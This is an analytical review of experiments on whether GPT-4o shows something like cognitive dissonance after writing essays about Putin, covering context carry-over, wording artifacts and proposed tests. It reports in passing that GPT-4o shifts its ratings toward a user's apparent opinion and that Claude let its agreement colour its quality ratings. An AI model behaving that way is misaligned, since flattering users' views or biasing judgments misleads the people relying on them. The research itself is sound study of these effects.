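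Both the arguments and the tone of an essay earlier in a conversation could shift a model's later answers. An essay praising Putin might dwell on economic growth in the 2000s and leave out the invasion of Ukraine. The model then has the growth in its input but has to supply the invasion from its parameters. The effect can also build up within a single answer, since starting with a word like "stability" makes a high rating of Putin more likely than starting with "repression" does.

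Lehr and colleagues found the shifts surprising because GPT-4o presumably still has information about the other side's arguments after writing the essay. GPT-4o's own essay contains no new evidence, so an ideal reasoner would have no grounds to change its rating. But GPT-4o has to compute a rating each time it answers, and the same information could support a 3 or a 5 on the scale from 1 to 7, depending on which parts of it the context makes more influential.

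### Why an instruction to ignore the essay does not remove it

Before asking for the ratings, the researchers told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the previous task, but the essay remained in the context window. The instruction may well weaken the essay's influence, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. To cancel that influence completely, the model would have to answer exactly as it would have without the essay, and nothing in the conversation shows what that answer would be.

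If the researchers had removed the essay from the conversation, as they did with each answered question, it could not have affected the model's later answers.

Every conversation included the same instruction to set the essay aside, so the studies don't show how much it helped. The shifts might have been much larger without it. The studies also don't show that GPT-4o had formed a new opinion that remained when it tried to disregard the essay, because a model that followed the instruction imperfectly would produce the same ratings.

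Lehr and colleagues suggested that carry-over, which they call a "context window effect", might be a second pathway alongside the mimicry of human psychology, because GPT-4o's ratings shifted substantially even under orders. They called this atypical of humans. We would expect carry-over to cause such a large shift, but the contrast with humans is weaker than they assumed, because students in the multilab replication changed their attitudes as much under orders as after a free choice.

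### Essays that GPT-4o did not write

In an August 2025 letter in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey tested the role of authorship directly. They repeated Study 1 three times, using the original prompts word for word. In each repetition, the essay was either for or against Putin, and either GPT-4o wrote it or the researchers supplied it in the user's message.

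They ran the first repetition through the chat interface, as in the original study. The second used OpenAI's programming interface (API), which avoids the instructions that OpenAI adds to conversations on its website. The third also used the API, but put all the messages and the essay into a single monologue, tagged as coming from either the model or the user. This removed the back-and-forth in which a model might appear to agree to a request and then carry it out.

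GPT-4o's ratings shifted in the direction of the essay in every condition of all three repetitions, even when the user had supplied the entire text. The model therefore does not need to have written the essay for the effect to appear. This is a serious problem for treating the effect alone as a sign of dissonance, because someone who reads another person's essay has done nothing inconsistent with their own opinion.

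Cummins and colleagues go further and describe the effect as independent of who wrote the essay. Their letter shows that the effect occurs with either author, but not that it is equally large with both, because it doesn't compare the sizes of the shifts. Suppose the gap between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin conditions were 1.4 points when GPT-4o wrote the essays and 0.9 points when the user supplied them (these numbers are made up). The ratings would follow the essay in every condition, but about a third of the 1.4-point gap would depend on who wrote it.

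People are persuaded more by improvising a speech than by listening to one. If the same were true of GPT-4o, an essay it wrote should shift its ratings more than an identical essay from the user. A test would need to use the same essays in both conditions, since otherwise one set might be more persuasive.

Two shifts of the same size could have different causes. When the user supplies the essay, part of the shift could come from demand inference. When the model writes the essay, part could instead come from self-consistency pressure, a tendency to keep later answers in line with its own earlier output. These two influences could happen to be equally strong, with carry-over contributing to both shifts.

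### Whether the context window is a rival explanation

The experiments support only the letter's argument about authorship. Its other argument is conceptual. Lehr and colleagues had rejected what they called the context window hypothesis because it could not explain the choice effect. Cummins and colleagues reply that "the context window is a fact, not a rival hypothesis". Everything a model does in a conversation, including anything one might call an analog of selfhood, depends on the text in its context window. The offer of a free choice is part of that text, so a difference between the choice conditions can't show that something other than the context caused it.

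This is right, and the name is badly chosen. But it doesn't rule out the narrower hypothesis Lehr and colleagues described, that favourable text tends to lead to more favourable text. That hypothesis can be tested, because it predicts that a given essay will produce the same shift no matter who wrote it or what the original request said about choice. Similarly, all human attitude change happens in the brain, but psychologists can still ask whether discomfort or self-observation causes it.

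The argument also does not support the letter's conclusion. If every effect is a context effect, then the ratings' dependence on context is no more evidence against an analog of selfhood than for one. Cummins and colleagues make a stronger point about the burden of proof. They cite evidence that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting can greatly alter a model's output, and say that Lehr and colleagues have not shown that the choice effect is any different.

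The pattern in Study 2 is some evidence that the effect of choice is different from an arbitrary sensitivity to wording. Such a sensitivity might be expected to raise all the ratings or lower all of them, but the free-choice wording pushed the ratings after the two essays in opposite directions, as it would for people in the textbook account. However, Lehr and colleagues did not predict this result, because they expected GPT-4o to be indifferent to choice. The study also used only one way of offering a choice and one way of giving an order, so the result could still be an accident of wording.

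Cummins and colleagues argue that dissonance would require the model to distinguish text it generated from text the user provided, and that it does not do this because all text enters the same context window. That last step is weak because the window also contains role tags, which identify who wrote each message. Developers train chat models on conversations in which these tags matter, since the model has to answer the user's questions and not its own. The model therefore has the information it needs to make the distinction, but experiments are needed to test whether it uses that information when rating a politician.

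Cummins and colleagues repeated Study 1 but not Study 2's comparison between free choice and orders, which is the basis of the case for selfhood. Their results strengthen the case that carry-over from earlier text is a cause of the essay effect, because the effect occurred even when GPT-4o had written nothing. They do not test the choice effect. That would require an experiment that varies both authorship and choice, to see whether being offered a choice still matters when someone else wrote the essay.

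Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge of anthropomorphism in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answering that they had only ever said that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and had explicitly denied that the results indicate sentience. They also say that new data "invalidate" the evidentiary claim made against them, but the opening paragraph, where they say this, does not describe the data. They have a fair point about their stated position on anthropomorphism, but they write in the reply's full title that GPT "reveals" a cognitive dissonance that is "alarmingly humanlike", which suggests more than mimicry.

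### Beliefs after reading, research and debate

If carry-over is a general property of language models, it should appear with other subjects and other kinds of text. Geng and colleagues looked for it in six models current in 2025. They asked each model a question, had it do a task that filled its context window with relevant material, and then repeated the question.

In the reading task, the model read up to 80,000 words at a time from political works such as *The Conservative Mind* or *Development as Freedom*. It had to support or oppose the positions in 51 survey items on subjects such as gun control and abortion. In the research task, the model searched the web for material on similar topics and wrote a report. The other two tasks used different questions, about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. In these, the model either debated another model or faced ten rounds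 of another model trying to persuade it. The table shows how often the models' stated beliefs changed.

| Stated beliefs that changed (%) | Reading | Research | Debate | Persuasion using facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | not tested | not tested |
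| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | not tested | not tested |

Reading is the closest parallel to the essays that Cummins and colleagues supplied, because the model has written none of the material. Although nobody was trying to persuade the models, their stated beliefs moved towards the politics of what they had read. They moved further after conservative texts, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the models' progressive starting point, since it left more answers that could change in a conservative direction. Debates are harder to interpret because a model's own arguments remain in the context window along with its opponent's.

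The percentages probably overstate the influence of the material. Random sampling can change a model's answer when it is asked the same question twice with nothing in between, and the main results don't show how often this happens. The research task gives a rough idea. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs changed after research, so random variation probably explains little of the 13.5% that changed after reading. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the figures for reading and research are so close that reading itself may have had little effect.

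Random variation is a bigger problem for a second measure, in which the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Geng and colleagues counted any movement toward the opposite side of the scale as a positive shift. If y₁ is the first rating and y₂ the second, the shift is y₂ − y₁ when y₁ is below 50 and y₁ − y₂ when it is above. A model that answers 40 or 70 at random, with equal probability and regardless of what it has read, will give a second rating of 55 on average. If it starts at 40, the average shift is 55 − 40 = 15, and if it starts at 70, the average shift is 70 − 55 = 15. The measured shift would average 15 points even though nothing had influenced the model. GPT-5's ratings moved by 29.2 points after a debate, and some of that could be random variation.

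The GPT-4o studies avoid this difficulty, because random variation affects all their conditions equally and cannot by itself create a gap between them.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. These choices changed too, though not always by the same amount as stated beliefs. After a debate, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its choices and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0%, although Claude's stated beliefs had changed much less than GPT-5's. In the persuasion task, stated beliefs mostly changed in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Earlier text can therefore affect what a model does as well as the ratings it gives, at least while that text remains in its context window.

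### Arguments or tone

Geng and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a text shifted the model's answers. They took three conservative works, three progressive works and ten of the survey topics, and used similarity in meaning to find the sentences most relevant to each topic. They then either masked those sentences or gave the model only those sentences to read.

Masking the sentences most relevant to the topic made no consistent difference. Grok 4 shifted 90% of its stated beliefs after reading the conservative works with the 200 most relevant sentences masked, the same share as after reading the complete text. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the material's broader framing rather than from specific information about the topic. That would fit the idea that a text's tone, as well as its argument, carries over into later answers.

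The study's results make the conclusion less certain. When Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences from the conservative works, 76.7% of its beliefs shifted, and with 50 sentences the figure was back at 90%. A few relevant sentences were thus almost enough, even if the model could also shift without them. A long book has thousands of sentences, so masking 200 of them may leave plenty of related argument in place. Each percentage also appears to rest on only about 30 answers, since the test used three works and ten topics. The 90% rate is far above Grok 4's 27.2% in the main experiment, so the chosen works and topics were not typical.

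GPT-4o might have written different essays when it was offered a choice. If those essays were more forceful, ordinary carry-over from them could have increased the choice effect, the gap in its later ratings between the two conditions. Lehr and colleagues checked this by having Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin in Study 2 on four measures of quality and favourability towards him. Adjusting for these measures did not noticeably reduce the choice effect. Four measures could miss differences in framing that affected GPT-4o, but the result makes it less likely that the essays caused the effect. The other systematic difference between the conditions was the request, which stayed in the context window along with the essay and either offered GPT-4o a choice or required it to obey.

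## What the free-choice instruction changes

The case for an analog of selfhood depends on the choice effect, so it matters whether the two requests differed only in choice. Lehr and colleagues say they did, but the full wording, which they published with the study, has several other differences.

### The two requests

Both requests open with the same words, including a statement that the team wants an essay casting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. The table compares the rest of the pro-Putin versions. The anti-Putin versions are the same with the sides reversed.

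| | Free choice | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | GPT-4o "can freely choose" the type of essay | GPT-4o "must write a pro-Putin essay" |
| Reason for wanting this side | The team already has a few anti-Putin essays and needs more pro-Putin ones | None |
| Task | Argue that Putin is either a good or a bad leader | Argue that Putin is a good leader |
| Last sentence | The task itself | "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin" |
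| Mentions of the favourable and unfavourable sides, including the opening | 3 and 3 | 4 and 1 |

In the GPT-4o study, only the free-choice request gives a reason for wanting one side, so that reason could have caused a difference between the conditions. This could not have happened in the multilab replication, where students in both conditions read that the committee needed arguments for the unpopular policy.

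The order is also much harsher than its human equivalent. In the replication, the experimenter just told low-choice students to begin, whereas GPT-4o's prompt used "must" and then "I insist". Insisting on praise for Putin resembles pressing a chatbot for something it might decline to write. If the harsh wording made GPT-4o more guarded, it might have kept its later ratings closer to neutral after either essay. That would shrink the gap between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin conditions under orders, even if GPT-4o did not treat a freely chosen essay as more its own than an ordered one.

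One pilot study offers some evidence for this. Its control essays were about statistics, so writing them didn't commit GPT-4o to any view of Putin. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o refused at least one question about Putin after all 20 control essays it was ordered to write, but after only 12 of the 20 written with the free-choice wording. The wording alone therefore seems to have affected its willingness to judge him. On the ChatGPT website, where the main studies took place, refusals were rare and control ratings were no closer to neutral after an order, so the harsh wording may not have had the same effect there.

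The requests also differ in how often they mention each side. The ordered pro-Putin request mentions the favourable side four times and the unfavourable side once, while the free-choice request mentions each three times. If the ratings simply reflected the words in the request, the order should have produced the larger shift, but it produced the smaller one.

The control requests deal with part of the problem, because one also contains "freely choose" and the other "must" and "I insist". Subtracting the control ratings therefore removes any general effect these phrases have on GPT-4o's opinion of Putin, but not any effect they have on how strongly the essay influences that opinion. The controls also can't show what the sentence about needing one kind of essay did, because neither control request contains it.

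### How arbitrary wording can change an answer

Small changes in wording can greatly change a language model's answers, even when they shouldn't matter. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They wrote 32 versions of each question, varying the order of the sets, their labels, whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set, and whether GPT-4 had to explain its answer.

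Since every set appeared equally often in each position and under each label, an unbiased model would have chosen the first option half the time. GPT-4 chose it 63% of the time. When the labels were A, B and C and the question was about the closer set, GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time. Llama 3.1 and the older GPT-3 had similar biases, but changes that reduced a bias in one model could increase it in another.

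These results weaken the argument that an arbitrary reaction to wording would push all of GPT-4o's ratings the same way, because wording can also strengthen an existing bias. GPT-4 chose the first option 70% of the time when the question asked for the closer set and 56% when it asked for the farther one. The word "closer" strengthened GPT-4's preference for the first option, even though the word itself does not favour that option. The free-choice wording could similarly make GPT-4o's ratings follow the essay more closely, whichever side the essay takes, without GPT-4o having any notion of a self.

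The comparison is limited because Brucks and Toubia used older models and a task with no clear right answer, where arbitrary cues can easily affect the response. The choice effect also matches the textbook dissonance pattern, which an arbitrary quirk would be less likely to produce. Still, their results show that a single pair of prompts can establish little.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the gap between pro-Putin and anti-Putin ratings varies across wordings of the offer of a choice with a standard deviation of 0.3 standardised units, and varies as much across wordings of the order. If an experimenter uses one wording of each, the choice of wording alone gives the difference between the two gaps a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, however many conversations the experimenter runs. With ten wordings of each, it falls to 0.13. Lehr and colleagues report a choice effect of 0.563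 with a standard error of 0.09, but that standard error includes only the variation between conversations with the same wording. Nobody has measured the variation between wordings, so it is unclear how much larger the real uncertainty is.

### Whether the essays themselves differed

Lehr and colleagues tested whether more forceful essays had caused the choice effect by having Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. The ratings covered how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear the writing was, and how satisfying the argument would be to someone who shared the writer's views.

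The last question replaced a direct question about how persuasive the essay was. In an early trial, Claude consistently refused to call the pro-Putin essays persuasive and seemed to give lower scores to the more favourable ones. It was apparently rating its agreement with the essay as much as the quality of the argument.

| Claude's average rating (1–7) | Pro-Putin, ordered | Pro-Putin, free choice | Anti-Putin, ordered | Anti-Putin, free choice |
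|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's view of Putin's leadership | 6.42 | 6.55 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| Positivity towards Putin | 6.28 | 6.41 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Clarity | 6.87 | 6.92 | 6.97 | 6.93 |
| Satisfaction to a like-minded reader | 5.74 | 5.71 | 6.26 | 6.17 |

The essays written with free choice differed only slightly from the ordered ones, and the differences do not match the choice effect. Free-choice essays were slightly more favorable to Putin, whichever side they argued. GPT-4o nevertheless rated Putin lower after writing the milder, freely chosen anti-Putin essays than after writing the ordered ones. The pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays were 5.36 points apart on the leadership measure with free choice and 5.37 under orders. When Lehr and colleagues added all four measures to their statistical model, the choice effect fell by about 6%, from 0.563 to 0.528.

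This is good evidence against GPT-4o simply taking more extreme positions when it had a choice, but weaker evidence that the essays were equivalent. Many of Claude's ratings were close to 1 or 7, where the scale leaves little room to distinguish a forceful essay from a very forceful one. The measures also don't capture which arguments an essay makes. For example, a pro-Putin essay about domestic stability might raise GPT-4o's rating of his impact on Russia more than an equally favourable essay about foreign policy. Free choice had its largest effect on that rating, so it would be worth comparing the essays' topics.

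An experimenter could avoid the problem by using the same essays in both conditions. Through the API, they could take an essay that GPT-4o wrote under orders, insert it as the model's reply to the free-choice request, and then ask for the ratings. Also inserting free-choice essays as replies to the order would show whether the effect depends on the essay or the request. Statistical adjustment can't separate the two, because each essay in Study 2 appeared only with the request that produced it.

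Claude's ratings also show that the choice was nominal, because GPT-4o followed the researchers' hint every time. The scores for the freely chosen pro-Putin essays are so close together (a standard deviation of 0.28) that none of the 150 essays can have been a clear attack on Putin.

### The pilot studies

Lehr and colleagues ran twelve pilot studies before settling on the procedure for Study 2. The essay effect was large in all of them, but the choice effect appeared in only some.

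The table shows the first nine pilots, each of which used a single question. Each gap is the difference between GPT-4o's average ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays, on the seven-point scale. The choice effect is the increase in the gap with free choice. Its approximate 95% margin of error is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Differences may not match exactly because of rounding.

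| Pilot | Leader and question | Conversations per essay condition | Gap, ordered | Gap, free choice | Choice effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Putin, overall leadership | 50 | 2.36 | 3.04 | 0.68 ± 0.26 |
| 2 | Putin, vision | 50 | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.52 ± 0.32 |
| 3 | Putin, leadership style | 50 | 3.14 | 3.26 | 0.12 ± 0.18 |
| 4 | Xi Jinping, overall leadership | 20 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 0.18 ± 0.36 |
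| 5 | Xi Jinping, overall leadership | 20 | 1.03 | 1.95 | 0.93 ± 0.40 |
| 6 | Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, overall leadership | 15 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.67 ± 0.41 |
| 7 | Putin, impact on Russia | 15 | 2.40 | 2.90 | 0.50 ± 0.31 |
| 8 | Putin, leadership style | 15 | 2.90 | 3.03 | 0.13 ± 0.35 |
| 9 | Putin, economic policies | 15 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.63 ± 0.50 |

Free choice increased the effect of the essays in the first two pilots, which surprised the researchers. When they compared each essay with the control essay, however, choice made a clear difference only for the anti-Putin essays. In the first pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 2.88 after an anti-Putin essay it was told to write and 2.10 after one it freely chose to write. After pro-Putin essays, its ratings were slightly lower with free choice, at 5.14 compared with 5.24.

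The third pilot was inconclusive, partly because the researchers had left ChatGPT's memory feature on. ChatGPT saved a memory in every free-choice control conversation and in none of the ordered ones, and the two control groups then gave noticeably different ratings. Comparing pro-Putin with anti-Putin essays avoids the faulty control groups, but it shows little effect of choice either. The fourth pilot switched to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, had only 20 conversations per condition, and was also inconclusive. The researchers wondered whether the first two results had been flukes or OpenAI had changed the model in between.

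In pilots 5 to 9, the researchers made the choice more conspicuous. After GPT-4o wrote the essay, they asked it to agree, in ten words or fewer, either that it had freely chosen to write it or that it had been given no choice. The choice effect was then clear in most of the pilots, including one about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, but was absent again for Putin's leadership style.

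In the two pilots about Xi, the choice effect was 0.18 points without the extra question and 0.93 with it. It rose because the gap after ordered essays shrank from 2.18 to 1.03 points, while the gap after freely chosen essays shrank only from 2.35 to 1.95. GPT-4o's ratings therefore seem to have followed the essay less once the model had acknowledged writing under orders. This fits both the idea that orders make an essay less informative about its writer's opinion and a version of dissonance theory in which orders reduce dissonance. The results give no sign that agreeing to have chosen freely created an extra drive towards consistency. However, the pilots were small, and the wording of the rating question changed slightly between them.

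The ratings of leadership style fit poorly with a dissonance account. In the third pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's style between 2.5 and 3 after a control essay, so a pro-Putin essay clearly contradicted its stated attitude. The pro-Putin essay raised the rating by more than two points, but giving GPT-4o a free choice rather than an order added only 0.1 points. GPT-4o's tendency not to give ratings much above 5 may have limited the effect.

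The twelfth pilot used the API and added a gentler no-choice condition, in which the researchers told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned to one side. The choice effect was 0.906 standardised units when measured against the order and 0.517 (P = 0.023) when measured against random assignment. Neither condition gave GPT-4o a choice, so some of the effect may come from the order's harsh wording. Lehr and colleagues suggest instead that an order makes the lack of choice more obvious. The difference between the two no-choice conditions could also be due to chance, since each condition had only about 20 conversations.

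In this pilot, GPT-4o often denied having chosen freely when the researchers asked it to confirm that it had. Lehr and colleagues concede that the denials were partly right, since they had steered GPT-4o towards one side. They reasoned that such denials should weaken the choice effect, but the effect was 0.940 with the confirmation question and 0.906 without it. GPT-4o's ratings seem to have depended more on the wording of the request than on whether it said it had a choice. Comparing conversations with and without a denial would test this more directly, but the published results do not separate them.

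Free choice widened the gap between favourable and unfavourable essays in all nine pilots in the table, and also in the last three pilots, so the choice effect is unlikely to be a fluke of one prompt about one politician. The team preregistered Study 2, so its significant result didn't come from searching through the pilots. But they had chosen the procedure after seeing which versions gave clearer results, and they acknowledge that producing the effect takes "some experimental finesse". Study 2 therefore doesn't show how large the effect would be with a typical way of offering a choice.

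### What the requester seems to want

Demand inference can easily explain an essay effect, and Lehr and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o adjusts its ratings to the user's apparent opinion. If a user mentions in passing that Putin is an underrated leader and later asks for an evaluation of him, GPT-4o rates him more favourably.

The same process explains the choice effect less easily. A person who insists on a pro-Putin essay probably seems more sympathetic to Putin than one who wants essays on both sides and happens to be short of favourable ones. Demand inference should therefore produce a larger shift when the essay is ordered, but in Study 2 the shift was larger when the model was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues suspected that demand inference had hidden part of the choice effect in their earlier pilots.

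They tested this suspicion in pilots 10 and 11, with 20 conversations per condition. In pilot 11, but not pilot 10, they told GPT-4o to disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions". The choice effect was 0.257 standardised units without this instruction (P = 0.067) and 0.865 with it (P = 0.001). The gap between pro-Putin and anti-Putin ratings also changed as they expected, falling from 1.75 to 1.50 without free choice and rising from 2.01 to 2.36 with free choice.

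The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable because the tenth pilot had no control group, so each of its standardised units corresponds to more points on the original scale. Even without that complication, the difference between the two choice effects is barely distinguishable from chance. The result may also have arisen because asking for "true perceptions" draws attention to what the writer of the essay really believes, and a free choice reveals more about that than an order does.

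Demand inference could still contribute if GPT-4o were responding to something other than the requester's opinion of Putin. The free-choice request is polite and describes a need, so a model trained to be helpful might stay more accommodating for the rest of the conversation. An experimenter could check for both kinds of demand inference by having the requester state an opinion that conflicts with the essay, such as dislike of Putin in a request for a pro-Putin essay. If either kind were affecting GPT-4o's ratings, they should move towards the requester's opinion and away from the essay's position.

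### What the writer seems to think

The most promising explanation that doesn't involve dissonance is that GPT-4o judges the essay's writer as an onlooker would in Bem's theory, treating a freely chosen essay as stronger evidence of the writer's opinion. People make this inference about each other. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro's government and asked them to estimate each writer's true attitude. Some students learned that the writer had chosen a side, and others that the writer had been assigned one. The students drew stronger conclusions from chosen essays, but they also tended to believe that writers agreed with the essays they had been assigned.

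GPT-4o's ratings in Study 2 have the same pattern. They shifted toward the essay's position even when the model was ordered to write it, and shifted further when it was given a free choice. Lehr and colleagues do not draw this comparison. One important difference is that Jones and Harris's students judged someone else's view, while the researchers asked GPT-4o for its own. That difference may matter less for a language model. GPT-4o answers by predicting what the assistant in the conversation would say next, and that assistant appears to have written the essay, so an estimate of the writer's opinion helps predict the next answer.

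Bayes' rule shows how a sensible reader would use the information about choice. All the probabilities here are invented. Suppose half of all possible writers admire Putin and half dislike him. After the free-choice request, with its hint that the team needs pro-Putin essays, 90% of admirers and 60% of critics write one. The probability that someone who wrote a pro-Putin essay admires him is then

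(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

If every writer obeys an order, the corresponding figure is (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5, so an essay written under orders gives no evidence of the writer's attitude.

Suppose also that admirers would rate Putin 5 on average and critics 3. The expected rating after a freely chosen pro-Putin essay is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. Reversing the probabilities for a freely chosen anti-Putin essay gives 3.8. After an ordered essay on either side, the expected rating is 4. Free choice widens the gap between pro- and anti-Putin essays by 0.4 points, close to the roughly 0.35 points in Study 2. The match is a result of the numbers chosen, but it shows that GPT-4o would need only a weak inference about the writer's view of Putin to produce an effect of this size.

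In this example the gap under orders is zero, whereas GPT-4o's was about three quarters as large as its gap with free choice. Carry-over could explain the gap under orders, since it should be similar in both conditions. GPT-4o might also make the same mistake as Jones and Harris's students, who treated an assigned essay as evidence of its writer's opinion. Psychologists call this mistake correspondence bias, and Study 2 can't separate its effect from carry-over.

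The main evidence against this explanation comes from the twelfth pilot, in which GPT-4o often denied that it had a choice. A writer who says they had no choice gives a good reason to discount the essay, yet the choice effect was no smaller.

### Separating the explanations

An experiment could combine the change of author that Cummins and colleagues tested with the offer of choice in Study 2. The experimenter would prepare a set of pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays and present each one as written by the model, the user or a third person, such as a journalist. The model would also be told whether the writer had chosen the side freely or written under orders. The model would give the ratings in every condition, and the essays would stay the same, so differences in their quality could not affect the results.

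The explanations make different predictions about what free choice does to the gap between pro-Putin and anti-Putin ratings.

| Explanation | The model is the writer | The user is the writer | A third person is the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over from the essay alone | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reaction to particular phrases | Effect varies with the phrases | Effect varies with the phrases | Effect varies with the phrases |
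| Demand inference | Smaller gap, because an order reveals more of what the requester wants | Larger gap, because a chosen essay reveals more of the user's opinion | No effect |
| Inference about the writer | Larger gap | Little effect | Little effect |
| Something like dissonance | Larger gap | No effect | No effect |

Each instruction would need several paraphrases, perhaps ten offers of choice and ten orders. Some offers should be blunt and some orders polite, and the statement that the team needs more essays of one kind should appear equally often with offers and orders. The experimenter could then separate the effect of choice from the effects of tone and the stated need, and measure how much it varies between wordings. Brucks and Toubia removed order and label bias by averaging over every combination of order and label. No list of paraphrases is complete, so averaging over them would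 not guarantee an unbiased answer, but a choice effect that appeared with most of them would be hard to attribute to one phrase.

Even this design can't distinguish inference about the writer from something like dissonance, because both predict a choice effect only when the model is the writer. Researchers could follow up by showing the same model the complete conversation in a fresh session, describing it as another writer's work, and asking how that writer would rate Putin. If the model predicted the same choice effect, inference about the writer would be enough to explain the original result. With a much smaller predicted effect, or none, the explanation would have to involve something specific to answering as the essay's own writer.

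## Imitating people or imitating the psychology literature

If GPT-4o treats a freely chosen essay as better evidence of its writer's opinion than an assigned one, it must have learned to do so from text, and the same is true of anything in the model that resembles dissonance. According to the imitation account, GPT-4o reproduces a pattern from human writing, but that pattern could have come from two different kinds of writing.

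Most people aren't thinking about psychology when they write. If people who volunteer to defend a position tend to come to believe it, their letters, memoirs and forum posts should show this, and a model that learns to predict such texts could pick up the tendency. A much smaller body of writing describes the tendency itself. Textbooks, papers and popular articles have retold the story of the one-dollar lie for more than sixty years. A model could learn from these that attitudes shift more after a free choice, and answer accordingly, even if real people's attitudes don't shift this way.

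A model that learned dissonance from people's behaviour might also have learned tendencies that no psychologist has described. Lehr and colleagues raise roughly this worry when they mention self-preservation and aggression. It would be much less alarming if the model had only learned about dissonance from the psychology literature and were reproducing a famous finding.

### What each version predicts

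The two versions differ most clearly over choice. In the textbook account, people who write under orders hardly change their attitudes, but in the multilab replication, the largest human experiment on the question, they changed as much as people who chose to write.

Dividing the shift under orders by the shift after a free choice gives a ratio for comparing GPT-4o with people and with the textbook account. On the strict textbook account, this ratio is close to 0. For the students in the replication, measured against the neutral-essay group, it was 0.94 for the change in attitude and 1.13 for the final rating. For GPT-4o, measured by the gap between pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays, it was 0.76. GPT-4o showed a choice effect that the students did not, which fits imitation of the literature. But its ratio is closer to the students' than to the textbook's, so imitation of the literature can explain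 only part of its behaviour. Context carry-over could account for its large shift under orders.

The size of the effects is less informative. The older literature and GPT-4o both show larger effects than the replication. GPT-4o's d of 2.75 for a freely chosen pro-Putin essay is probably close to the 2.40 in Croyle and Cooper's original experiment only by coincidence, because d depends heavily on how much the ratings vary. A model that copied the literature might also overshoot, because textbooks usually give the direction of an effect but seldom its size in scale points.

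Changing the procedure would be a better test. If GPT-4o learned the choice effect from people's behaviour, the effect should survive in a task that no psychologist has used, as long as the model still argues for a position and has some choice about doing so. If it learned the effect from descriptions of experiments, the effect should weaken as the task looks less like those descriptions. Disguising the wording should have the same consequences. Neither prediction is strict, because a model could learn a general rule from the literature, such as "people come to believe what they freely say", and apply it in situations the literature never mentions.

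The replication is also an imperfect guide to what a model would learn from people, because the experimenters decided at random who wrote under which script. In everyday life, most people who freely choose to praise a politician already liked him, while a speechwriter under orders may not. Ordinary text should therefore contain a strong link between freely chosen praise and later favourable remarks, even if writing never changed anyone's attitude. A model that learned this link would show a choice effect even with no psychology in its training data. GPT-4o's choice effect therefore doesn't prove that it imitated the literature, even if the replication is right about people.

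### Whether dissonance was already in the language

Lehr and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's behaviour that language must carry consistency effects, though they had seen no obvious reason to expect them there. They suggest that language is enough to transmit the tendency but not necessary for having it, since other researchers have reported similar effects in monkeys and rats.

In this argument, language is a by-product of human thinking that may or may not carry traces of dissonance. But written text also includes the psychology literature on dissonance, which explicitly describes the tendency and explains when to expect it. If GPT-4o learned the pattern from that literature, we can't infer from its behaviour whether ordinary language carries traces of dissonance. Another reason to expect something like a choice effect from ordinary text is that people who choose to praise something tend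 to approve of it.

Lehr and colleagues have a point against the idea that GPT-4o simply copied the literature. Textbooks describe how groups of people behaved on average, and they contain few conversations in which an assistant writes an essay on request and then gives its own opinion. To reproduce the behaviour they describe, GPT-4o would have to connect its situation with the participants' and adjust its ratings to match. It would also have to do this after being asked for its "true perceptions", although a model that knew the literature could equally well conclude that the essay should make no difference.

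The study's wording may have made that connection easier. Lehr and colleagues describe their free-choice request as a typical instruction from human dissonance experiments. *Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises the general practice of reusing wording from published studies, because a model may then reproduce text patterns it learned in training. It recommends tests that the model cannot have seen.

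### Simulated characters with a theory written into them

If a model imitates dissonance readily, it should do so when playing an ordinary person in a classic experiment. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) simulated such experiments with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They used Concordia, a simulator that works like a tabletop role-playing game. A "game master" describes the situation, the language model writes what a character does next, and the game master decides the result.

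Each character had a generation, a random personality and a set of invented childhood memories. Most also had what the researchers call a decision logic, a fixed series of questions that the model answered on the character's behalf before each action. The answers went into the model's context window and influenced what the character did. The researchers wrote three versions, each based on one of the theories of attitude change:

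- The Festinger version lists three of the character's attitudes and three beliefs, then looks for any contradiction among them and the character's behaviour. If it finds an important one, it records that the character feels discomfort, proposes three ways to resolve the contradiction and adds the most plausible to the character's memory as a thought.
- The Aronson version works the same way but reacts only to contradictions that threaten the character's view of themselves as moral or competent.
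- The Bem version asks what kind of person the character is, what kind of situation this is, and what such a person would do in it.

A fourth kind of character, called "Minimal", had no decision logic.

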